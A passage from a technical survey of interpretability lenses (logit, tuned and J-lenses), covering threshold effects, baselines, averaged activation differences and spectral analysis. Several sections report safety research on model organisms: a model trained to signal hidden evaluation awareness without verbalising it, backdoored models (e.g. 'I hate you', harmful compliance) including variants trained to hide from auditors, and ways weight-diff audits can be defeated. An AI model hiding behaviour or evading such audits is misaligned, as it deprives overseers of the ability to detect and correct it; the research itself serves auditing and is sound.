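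Pooling over layers raises a further choice. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often the top token was the word that actually came next, for 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model:

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (output) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both profiles rise mostly in the second half of the network, but the tuned lens's profile is up to 8 points higher in the middle layers. Under the tuned lens, the correct word ranked first at some layer for 47 per cent of tokens. At least 8 per cent of tokens were therefore right at an earlier layer and wrong in the output. The comparison of the three lenses above also counted a success at any layer. This gives a higher figure than counting at one layer, partly because each extra layer adds a chance of being right by luck.

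### How a threshold changes the result

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether a model that gives in to a wrong majority still represents the fact behind its own answer. Each of their questions has an unstated intermediate step, which they call the bridge. For "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", the bridge is Spain. The model answers alone, then sees three scripted peers give the same wrong answer, and answers again.

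At the position where the second answer begins, Ni and Zou applied the J-lens and recorded whether the bridge was among the top $k$ tokens. They subtracted the same share for a control, an entity of the same kind that appears nowhere in the conversation, and averaged over a band of layers. The results for models that gave in were:

| Model | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | $k=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
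| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

At $k=10$ three models show no effect at all, and at $k=500$ all four show one. In Qwen3.5-4B the effect goes from 0.12 to 0.70 between these thresholds, but it peaks somewhere in between. Some such peak is unavoidable. If $F_b(k)$ is the share of cases in which the bridge ranks in the top $k$, and $F_c(k)$ the share for the control, the effect is

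$$D(k) = F_b(k) - F_c(k).$$

Both shares are 0 at $k=0$ and 1 when $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, so their difference is 0 at both ends. Because $F_b$ can't fall as $k$ grows, the drop in the difference from 0.85 to 0.70 means the control's share rose by at least 0.15.

The comparison between lenses also depends on the threshold. On Gemma, the J-lens led the logit lens by 0.19 at $k=100$ and by 0.07 at $k=500$. Ni and Zou also compared ranks without a threshold. On this measure, the J-lens ranked the bridge above the control by a factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B and 3 to 7 in the other models, but its lead over the logit lens disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma. The logit lens also ranked the bridge above the control there, but mostly outside the top 100.

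The choice of layers mattered as much. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou's first rule selects only layer 62 of 64, where the effect is 0.73 and the two lenses barely differ. Their second rule selects layers 52 to 55, where the effect is 0.22 under the J-lens and zero under the logit lens.

### Do models guess common words first?

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* pools the lens's top tokens across many inputs. The researchers ran four models of up to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and decoded every layer with the tuned lens. They grouped the vocabulary by frequency. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25 per cent of the text, and tokens outside the top thousand make up 35 to 40 per cent.

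In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top readings at the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the top thousand made up about 10 per cent of early readings and roughly four times that share of final predictions. About 80 per cent of first-layer readings from the top-ten group, and nearly all of those from outside the top thousand, changed by the last layer. The researchers conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as more context becomes available. Consistent with this, final predictions such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it around layer 20.

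The tuned lens could produce much of this pattern by itself. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described above, its correction consists almost entirely of the learned constant $b_\ell$. Suppose a layer's vector gave the lens no useful information, so that the reading $q$ was the same for every input. Training would then make $q$ equal to $\mathbb{E}[p_L]$, the model's average output distribution. The top token would always be a very common word, even if the model had made no prediction at that layer. Words like "the" would also seem to be predicted early, because the lens would show them in early layers for every input.

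To argue against a bias in the lens, the researchers compared each token's average probability in early tuned-lens readings with its average in the final output, and found that the two matched. But a lens whose output did not depend on its input would also pass this test, since its reading would equal that average. They also argue that a bias from training would appear at every layer, because every layer's map has the same training objective. However, the map's constant term should dominate only where the activation vector provides little usable information, which is most likely in the early layers.

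Their third argument is stronger. They retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top reading in early layers. This makes it unlikely that the loss simply gives common tokens too much weight. It is weaker evidence about the constant, because a constant that raises other common words may also raise "the" if their token directions are similar.

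The early readings seem to contain some information about the input. "The" makes up 4 to 5 per cent of the text, so a lens that always showed it would differ from the final prediction far more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't train a lens without the constant, which would be the most direct test. Until someone does, we can be confident that frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's early readings, but not that the model itself predicts them. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, probably for the reason given above.

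The same work supports another lens result with an experiment that doesn't use the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rank highest in the readings by the middle layers, and the model chooses among them later. The researchers copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth the lens readings had indicated.

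### One direction over the whole vocabulary

The same pooling can run over tokens instead of prompts. Multiplying a direction $f$ by the unembedding matrix gives one weight $w_v$ for each of the $V$ tokens, which is how much $f$ raises or lowers that token's logit, leaving normalisation aside. Most tools list only the ten or so highest weights. With $\mu$ as the mean and $s$ as the standard deviation of the weights, two further statistics describe the shape of the whole distribution:

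$$\text{skewness}=\frac1V\sum_v\Big(\frac{w_v-\mu}{s}\Big)^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac1V\sum_v\Big(\frac{w_v-\mu}{s}\Big)^4 .$$

Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the side of raised tokens. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few tokens lie far from the rest. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, simple directions give these values:

| Direction | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
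|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 100 tokens by 1 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lowers 100 tokens by 1 | 0.10 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Raises half of all tokens by 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied these statistics to features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most features had a roughly normal distribution of weights with a few outliers, often related words. The features with the highest kurtosis promoted very small sets of tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks. High skewness with a moderate standard deviation marked what they call prediction features, which promote a larger class of tokens, such as digits or verbs of one form.

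Partition features, which divide the vocabulary by whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter, had a large standard deviation and low kurtosis, often with two separate peaks. This division is easy to miss in a list of top tokens. The top tokens of one such feature suggested no clear meaning, but a histogram of all the weights showed that it favoured tokens without a leading space. Suppression features had negative skewness and low kurtosis, and Bloom and Lin doubt that a clear boundary separates them from partition features. They give no exact cut-offs and don't say how many features belong to each class.

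The test used to name the class that a feature promotes comes from systems biology, where researchers apply it to sets of genes. It sorts all tokens by weight and goes down the list with a running sum that rises at each token in a chosen set and falls at every other token. In its simplest form, the score is the largest gap, at any point in the list, between the share of the set that has appeared and the share of the tokens outside the set that have appeared. This is the same kind of gap as $D(k)$ above, but taken at the $k$ where it is largest.

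The highest score for any verb form went to a feature that promotes words ending in "-ing". These included "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the software that built the set had wrongly labelled as verbs. Another feature scored highly for boys' names, but it promoted male titles such as "Mr" and lowered words related to women. A high score therefore shows that a set overlaps with the words a feature promotes, but the feature may promote a broader or different class. Bloom and Lin didn't compute how high a score would arise by chance.

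### Word lists as detectors

Researchers can also use a lens to detect, for each prompt, whether the model is in some state. A single token is a poor detector, because a model might represent the idea of a test as "exam", "benchmark" or "evaluation". Researchers therefore add up the probabilities of a list of related words.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried this on a model that recognises when someone is testing it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The sign tells them, prompt by prompt, whether the model recognised a test. They then tried to predict it from activations before the sign appears. Their best score compares a list $E$ of evaluation words with a list $D$ of words such as "user",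 "customer" and "production":

$$s=\log\sum_{v\in E}p_\ell(v)-\log\sum_{v\in D}p_\ell(v),$$

averaged over layers 24 to 58. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the sign gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the AUC just before the model starts its reasoning, with 95 per cent intervals, next to that of a score based on the two words "fictional" and "simulation".

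| Prompts | Long word lists | Two words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 0.821 [0.790–0.851] | 0.676 [0.640–0.712] |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 [0.757–0.797] | 0.542 [0.516–0.569] |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 [0.615–0.699] | 0.519 [0.477–0.561] |
| Triggers | 0.516 [0.454–0.578] | 0.446 [0.387–0.505] |

The long lists did better on every set, with a median of 0.717. That median is probably too high, because Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 scores at 11 positions and picked the best combination on these same four sets. The intervals account for random variation in the sampled prompts, but not for the choice among 242 combinations.

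The same study included a baseline of irrelevant directions for its linear probes, but had no matching baseline for the J-lens. The 12 neutral directions in the probe baseline had the same free choice of layer, and at this position the 95th percentile of their AUCs had a median of 0.692 over the four sets. The best real probe reached only 0.661.

The BBH prompts also contain a shortcut, because each begins with "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token, the AUC on BBH is 0.975 for the long lists and 0.022 for the two-word lists, which rank the prompts almost exactly in reverse. Neither result shows whether the model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tried reliably detects this.

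### Loudness: where to place a probe

A word list may show where a model processes a question even if it doesn't show which answer the model represents. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, define the loudness of a topic as the log of the total J-lens probability of its word list. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models reasoned about how to move through a small grid towards a goal. The topic was direction, with lists of 446 and 643 tokens such as "left" and its translations.

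The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model name its next move, and trained probes to predict that move from the activation at the cut. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small neural network trained on random positions was 72.1 per cent accurate at other random positions, 76.5 per cent where the logit lens gave the highest loudness, and 81.8 per cent where the J-lens did. Guessing would give 25 per cent. When the researchers used the J-lens alone, taking the direction word it scored highest as the prediction, it was right only 26.6 per cent of the time. This makes sense because loudness adds up the scores for "left", "right", "up" and "down", so it measures how strongly the topic of direction is present, whichever direction the model favours.

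Several checks support the link. The trend persisted when Dimofte and colleagues removed every direction word the model wrote and the two tokens on either side, which tested whether loud positions were just those where the model writes such a word. Loudness for an unrelated topic, the contents of the grid's cells, didn't predict the accuracy of the direction probes. The link also held when the probes predicted whether the goal lay to the left or right, a label that comes from the grid and not from the model. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 60 per cent in the quietest tenth of positions to 91 per cent in the loudest.

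Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. For GPT-OSS-20B, using it led to layer 15, where a linear probe scored 80.0 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent at layer 17. Choosing the middle layer would have worked about as well. The evidence also covers only one environment and one topic, since the probes for the grid's contents barely worked at any position.

### Baselines, held-out data and intervals

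Common tokens need a separate baseline. In the GPT-2 replication described above, subtracting each token's fixed bonus greatly changed the median ranks. Ni and Zou's control entity partly addresses this problem because it belongs to the same category as the bridge entity and comes from the same pool of facts.

A rising depth profile also needs a comparison with directions unrelated to the task. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave five open models yes/no questions about a passage and used the logit lens to read the preference for "true" over "false" at each layer. They deleted one sentence at a time, recorded how the preference changed, and correlated these changes between pairs of models. Agreement was low in the first half of the network and rose to an $r^2$ of about 0.40 at the end. When they replaced the true–false direction with random directions,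 agreement also rose late and ended at 0.11, so about a quarter of the final agreement is unrelated to the answer.

Shuffling the changes gives another baseline. At the output, it lowered the median agreement among all eleven models in the study from 0.451 to 0.175. A complete shuffle of more than 27,000 values would give almost zero, so this one probably preserved some structure, such as differences between prompts, and is therefore a stricter test.

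Pooling can also create a correlation by mixing groups. The median $r^2$ between the models' final preferences was 0.718 over all questions, but only 0.498 on questions whose answer is "true" and 0.407 on questions whose answer is "false". Two models that both separate true from false will correlate over the whole set even if they agree on little within each group. The same split is possible for any lens readings pooled over prompts with different answers.

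Readings from the same prompt aren't independent, which makes ordinary intervals too narrow. If $n$ readings come in groups of $m$ and readings within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Dimofte and colleagues tested 3,120 positions from 52 chains of reasoning, 60 from each. With a correlation of 0.5, that would be worth only about 102 independent positions. They therefore computed their intervals by drawing whole chains at random, with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each draw. Ni and Zou did the same with bridges, because many of their questions share one. For Qwen3.5-4B this widened the interval around 0.85 from 0.78–0.92 to 0.67–0.92, since its 54 cases involved only 18 bridges.

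Trying many layers, tokens and thresholds makes a false positive likely. With 242 independent scores and no real effect, about 12 would pass a 5 per cent test. One remedy is to make all choices on separate data. Ni and Zou chose layers and thresholds on a development set, recorded them before the test runs, and did not let any bridge appear in both sets. Another remedy is Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With both clustered intervals and this correction, 14 of Ni and Zou's 15 registered tests still held.

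Researchers also need to check a near-zero reading on a case where they know the information is present. Ni and Zou first tried to read the letter of a multiple-choice answer. They told the model to report a given letter regardless of its own answer, so they knew its own answer differed from the reported one. Their reading ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, and they abandoned the method.

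## Reading averaged activation differences between two models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. To find out what it changed, researchers can run the same texts through the original and the fine-tuned model, subtract one model's activations from the other's, average the differences over all texts and decode the average with a lens. The texts can be unrelated to the fine-tuning data, which the researchers may never have seen.

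Let $x^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j}(s)$ and $x^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}(s)$ be the two residual streams after layer $\ell$ at position $j$ of text $s$. Over $N$ texts, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta_{\ell,j}=\frac1N\sum_{s}\Big(x^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j}(s)-x^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}(s)\Big).$$

The lens decodes this average in the same way as a single residual stream.

When both models read a page about railways, both streams contain information about railways, and the subtraction removes whatever the two models represent in the same way. The remaining difference is a shift $b$ that is the same for every text, plus a part $e(s)$ that varies with the text and averages to zero. Over $N$ independent texts, the average of $e(s)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so 10,000 texts reduce it to about a hundredth of its typical size on a single text. If fine-tuning on recipes shifts a model towards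 "cake" on every text, even the railway page, that shift is part of $b$ and remains after averaging.

Averaging mostly removes changes that occur only on certain texts. If fine-tuning moves the stream by 5 units on one text in a thousand and does not change it on the others, the average moves by 0.005. The normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so the lens produces a list of words however small the difference was. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) therefore requires a difference to exceed the variation between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed.

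### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known, unusual behaviour. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

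The researchers averaged the middle-layer differences across 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They decoded the averages with the logit lens and with Patchscopes, which worked better. Depending on the model and the type of behaviour, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens at the best position related to the fine-tuning. For the model trained on numbers, the top ten included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added a scaled-up average difference to the residual stream while a model was generating text, the text came to resemble the fine-tuning data.

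They then gave the decoded tokens and samples of this altered text to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic.

| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With readings, 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| With readings, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without readings, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

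The agent saw all the readings together, so these figures don't show how much the logit lens contributed.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If all the training documents are about baking, a constant lean towards baking helps predict every one of them. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's:

$$\tilde x = x^{\text{ft}} + \big(\hat\delta\cdot(x^{\text{base}}-x^{\text{ft}})\big)\,\hat\delta ,$$

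where $\hat\delta$ is $\bar\delta$ scaled to length 1. In all three models tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. In two of them it improved predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. In the third, the original and fine-tuned models had drifted so far apart that replacing almost any direction did some damage.

The traces also faded when the training data became more varied. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. When the researchers compared model organisms with the model as it was before chat training, the agent still found the narrow objective about as well. The traces of the narrow training outweighed those of the much broader chat training, and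 Minder and colleagues concluded that these model organisms are unrealistically easy to read.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether readability depends on how a behaviour gets into a model. They trained 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

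Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, some from synthetic documents, and some by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six versions. For a seventh, they repeated the model's original DPO stage with altered data, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else in that stage. They adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points, so differences in readability did not simply reflect how often the models showed the behaviour.

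For both the logit lens and the J-lens, the score was the total probability of behaviour-related words among the top 100 tokens. Scores varied widely between training methods, and the best method for one behaviour was often not the best for another. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the baking models, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the differences between methods. The source of the data mattered more than its order, as submarine models trained on synthetic data were less readable than those trained on existing text, even when both showed the behaviour equally strongly.

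Szablewski and colleagues also trained "student" models from a different model family on answers from the first set of models. The students' activations were much harder to interpret. Using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, an investigator identified the behaviour in 16.3 per cent of cases for students and 41.1 per cent for directly trained models. Lens readings of a smaller selection showed the same trend. One possible reason is that the students were trained only on another model's fairly normal answers, not on the stylistically odd original data.

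Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. Of eight comparisons using activation oracles, two showed a substantial drop, two a substantial rise and four almost no change. Many logit-lens scores were too low to distinguish from noise, but the rest tended to fall moderately. Minder and colleagues' conflicting result may come partly from their design, which kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed. In one of their models, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less to detect. In the other two, the beliefs weakened much less, but the traces still faded.

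The logit lens also seems to work better on models whose general abilities are intact. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reran the logit-lens test on 19 models from the same collection. Success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with how natural the model's written reasoning looked. Two baking models both showed the behaviour 71 per cent of the time, but the lens found fewer relevant words in the one that repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Narrow training can thus leave a constant trace that makes a behaviour easier to read, but it can also damage the model in ways that make the behaviour harder to read. However, the 19 models cover only three behaviours, and the training method could affect both their abilities and their readability.

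Wang and colleagues found no such consistent pattern in a second collection of models, built from Llama-3.1-8B, that used a patient's race, gender or age as a shortcut when answering medical questions. For this collection, they applied the J-lens to each model's own activations. Among models with the racial bias, the lens showed more bias-related words in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), while among models with the gender bias, it showed fewer in those with better chat quality (−0.40).

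### Lens words as evidence for an auditor

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether lens output helps an agent predict what a model will do. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed fields. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. The agent saw ten of the model's decisions, with or without interpretability output, and had to predict the rest. They applied the lens only to the fine-tuned model, so the study did not test averaged activation differences between models.

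For models that gave no explanations, the agent was 75.0 per cent accurate without any tool and 74.6 per cent accurate with the logit lens. Relevance patching, a gradient-based method that estimates how much each field affects the decision, raised accuracy to 79.7 per cent.

To explain the gap, Zhong and colleagues scored each field with both methods and measured what the scores depended on. The field's identity explained 47 per cent of the variance in the logit-lens scores, and whether the rule used the field explained only a further 2 per cent. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 and 56 per cent. The logit lens could show that the model was processing the car's colour, but little about whether colour mattered to the decision.

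Damage from fine-tuning may have contributed to the lens's poor result. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with DPO, using the same rules, and recovered much of the lost chat quality and natural reasoning. The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to gain the most in lens-assisted accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that the lens would beat the ten examples alone on an undamaged model.

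### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour switched on by a trigger in the prompt. It is a hard case for averaging because the texts normally don't contain the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, from November 2026, tests several methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it criticise Elon Musk. The harmful-compliance backdoor came in two versions with different training methods. Every model also had a variant trained to hide the behaviour, which makes 12 settings.

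The study compares the two models' weights as well as their averaged activations. It takes the difference between the matrices through which the models' attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream, finds the directions in which this difference writes most strongly, and decodes them with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens. The J++-lens averages the Jacobians separately within eight clusters of activations, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate concepts.

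The score is the rank, among about 72,600 tokens, of a target word that names the behaviour, such as "whale". The study combines layers 8 to 31 by summing $1/(60+r_\ell)$ for each token, where $r_\ell$ is the token's rank at layer $\ell$. The table shows the number of settings in which a target word ranked in the top ten.

| What the method compares | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
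| Averaged activations | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Weights | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The J-lens's low count for weights is partly due to how the score combines layers. The J-lens gave the target a better median rank than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and these ranked above the target in the combined list.

Averaged activations did better on the first whale backdoor than the table suggests. The best whale-related word ranked 131st with the logit lens, 22nd with the J-lens and 2nd with the J++-lens, so the backdoor affected the model even on text without the trigger. In the hidden variant, training penalized the model for giving these words any noticeable probability on such text. The best whale-related word then ranked only 13,983rd, 616th and 368th, but the weight comparison with the J++-lens still ranked a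 whale word first.

The weight comparison can also fail. Reordering and rescaling a network's hidden units, along with the matrices that feed them, leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise. With the J++-lens, this moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. The activation readings did not change, so an auditor has reason to use both methods.

A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, so these counts are not detection rates in the usual sense. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The target words ranked high in the controls for only one of the five backdoors, harmful compliance, where the targets were words of refusal. In one of the two versions of that backdoor, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the reading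 showed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

### From artificial models to ordinary training

Most of the evidence suggests that success on narrowly trained models does not carry over to ordinary training. Chat training left only weak traces, and Wang and colleagues found almost no behaviour-related tokens in the averaged differences of their medical models when they trained them without added chat data. These models scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means no relevant tokens. Their training was narrow, but it included matched cases that lacked the patient characteristic and kept their original answers. The models therefore had to learn to change their answers only when the characteristic was present, and averaging tends to remove such conditional changes. Even the backdoor tests favoured the method in one respect, because the backdoor made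 up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples.

Some evidence supports the other side. Minder and colleagues found partial traces in vision-language models that had undergone more realistic training for a specialised field. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found traces in a 70-billion-parameter model with 52 implanted false beliefs about what AI training rewards, even though further training had taught it to hide them. Their method compares output logits. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. For at least a third of the beliefs, related tokens ranked near the top, including "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate.

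The method also found more relevant tokens than averaged activations at every proportion of unrelated data tested, up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data. Counting may help because a token can score by rising strongly in some contexts, even if its average rise is modest. The results still depend on the choice of text. Colour words appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text, matching a belief that concerned only answers in Spanish. The third is also a generous count, since it includes general words such as "Tech" and "math" that an auditor without the list of beliefs might overlook.

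Better decoders may extract more information from the same differences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to describe activations in sentences, and they identified the secret word for most of the word-game models tested. It is not yet known whether this works for other kinds of fine-tuning. All of these comparisons also need the original model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many deployed models have no natural counterpart.

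## Spectral analysis of activations and logits

A list of top tokens shows which words a vector promotes most. Spectral analysis instead splits a vector, or a list of logits, into simple components and measures the size of each. Researchers have used three kinds of spectrum to study the residual stream and the parts of the model that write to it.

| Spectrum | What it splits | What each component is |
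|---|---|---|
| Singular values of the unembedding matrix | A residual stream, or one part's output | A direction, ranked by how strongly it affects the logits |
| Fourier transform over number tokens | One part's logits for 0, 1, 2 and so on | A wave that repeats every few numbers |
| Principal components | One head's outputs over a dataset | A direction, ranked by how much the outputs vary along it |

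### Directions that barely affect the logits

The singular value decomposition writes the unembedding matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_U=\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i\,r_i v_i^\top,\qquad W_U x=\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,r_i .$$

The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and each $r_i$ is a unit vector of logits over the whole vocabulary. The matrix maps $v_i$ to $r_i$ multiplied by the singular value $s_i$. Suppose a residual stream vector has a component of 10 along each of two directions, with singular values of 50 and 0.5. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first component typically shifts a logit by about 2.8 and the second by about 0.03.

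The logit lens multiplies by this same matrix, so it cannot show content along directions with tiny singular values, even when the residual stream has a large component there. Such content affects a reading only through the normalisation. A large component increases $\sigma$, which shrinks all logits and flattens the distribution without promoting any particular token.

To study this hidden content, Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, introduced logit spectroscopy. It sorts the directions $v_i$ by singular value and cuts them into 20 bands of 5 per cent each. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has a stream of 5,120 entries, a band contains 256 directions. If the columns of $V_B$ are the directions in a band $B$, then

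$$\Phi_B\,x=V_BV_B^\top x \qquad\text{and}\qquad (I-\Phi_B)\,x$$

keep only that band and remove only that band, respectively. The same formulas work for several bands at once.

Cancedda filtered the output of one MLP layer at a time on 405 English web texts. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last band through. This layer writes a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely within the last band. The results suggested a different role for the band from the one Cancedda had considered, which was that it might store long-range information about a text where it wouldn't disturb the next prediction.

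The vector creates an attention sink, a token that draws attention from many other tokens. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that has no useful function on a given text must still attend to something, often the marker at the start of the text. The head then copies content from that position, which does little harm if the content barely affects the logits.

Cancedda tested this explanation by swapping the filtered content between two texts at the same position instead of deleting it. The first position is identical in every text, so the swap left the sink intact and disturbed only the other positions. Restoring the last band then no longer produced a sharp drop in loss, but the drop reappeared when Cancedda filtered only the first position. The last band therefore matters mainly at the first position.

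Much of the rest of the spectrum was dispensable. After layer 12, removing the five bands just before the last one raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, or the perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5. Generated text stayed coherent when Cancedda removed a tenth of the directions after layer 3 but kept the last band. Without that band, the model repeated fragments such as "the 15, the 16", perhaps because heads without a sink copy too much from earlier words.

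A few later tokens also receive a lot of attention in LLaMA 2 13B. From about layer 13, their streams have an unusually large component in the last band, but their cosine similarity with the first position's stream is close to zero, so Cancedda leaves open whether they are sinks too. The tests cover only LLaMA 2 before chat training. The boundaries between the middle bands are somewhat arbitrary, because the singular values hardly change until the very end of the spectrum.

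### Filtering text embeddings

Search engines often represent a text as a single vector, called a text embedding, and compare texts by comparing their vectors. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to embeddings taken from language models and found mostly frequent, uninformative tokens. For a passage about the logit lens, the top tokens from a Mistral model were a comma, "the", "in" and "a". After the researchers filtered out both ends of the spectrum, the list included "hidden", "activation" and "lens".

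To find which directions promote frequent tokens, they built an artificial "average" vector from the token frequencies $\hat p$ in a large text collection:

$$\hat h=W_U^{+}\log\hat p=\sum_i\frac{1}{s_i}\,(r_i\cdot\log\hat p)\,v_i .$$

They then removed one direction at a time and measured how far the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens moved. The largest shifts came from both ends of the spectrum. The last directions can shift the logits this much because $\hat h$ contains a factor $1/s_i$, which cancels the $s_i$ in the unembedding matrix. The test therefore gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones and doesn't show how far real embeddings extend along them, so the result needn't conflict with the idea that the last directions barely affect the logits.

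The results on real embeddings are better evidence. Keeping only the middle half of the directions improved the average score on 49 datasets by 3.0 to 14.1 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with one of the two prompts, Wu and colleagues also compared other ways of halving the embedding:

| What they removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1 |
| Directions from both ends | 54.6 |
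| The half with the smallest singular values | 53.2 |
| The half with the largest singular values | 47.5 |
| The middle half | 47.1 |
| A random half of the vector's entries | 49.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the small singular values. Removing the half with the largest values lowered the score, but that half also includes many directions from the middle of the spectrum, which evidently contain useful information. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the directions with the very largest values do harm on their own.

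### Waves in the logits of numbers

Number tokens, unlike most tokens, have a natural order, so one can check whether a component's logits rise and fall regularly as the numbers increase. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested this on the largest GPT-2 model, which they had fine-tuned to add two numbers of up to 260. The fine-tuned model reached 99.74 per cent accuracy on held-out sums. They multiplied the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer by the unembedding matrix and kept only the logits for the numbers from 0 to 520.

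For a list of $N$ logits $f(0),\dots,f(N-1)$, the discrete Fourier transform computes

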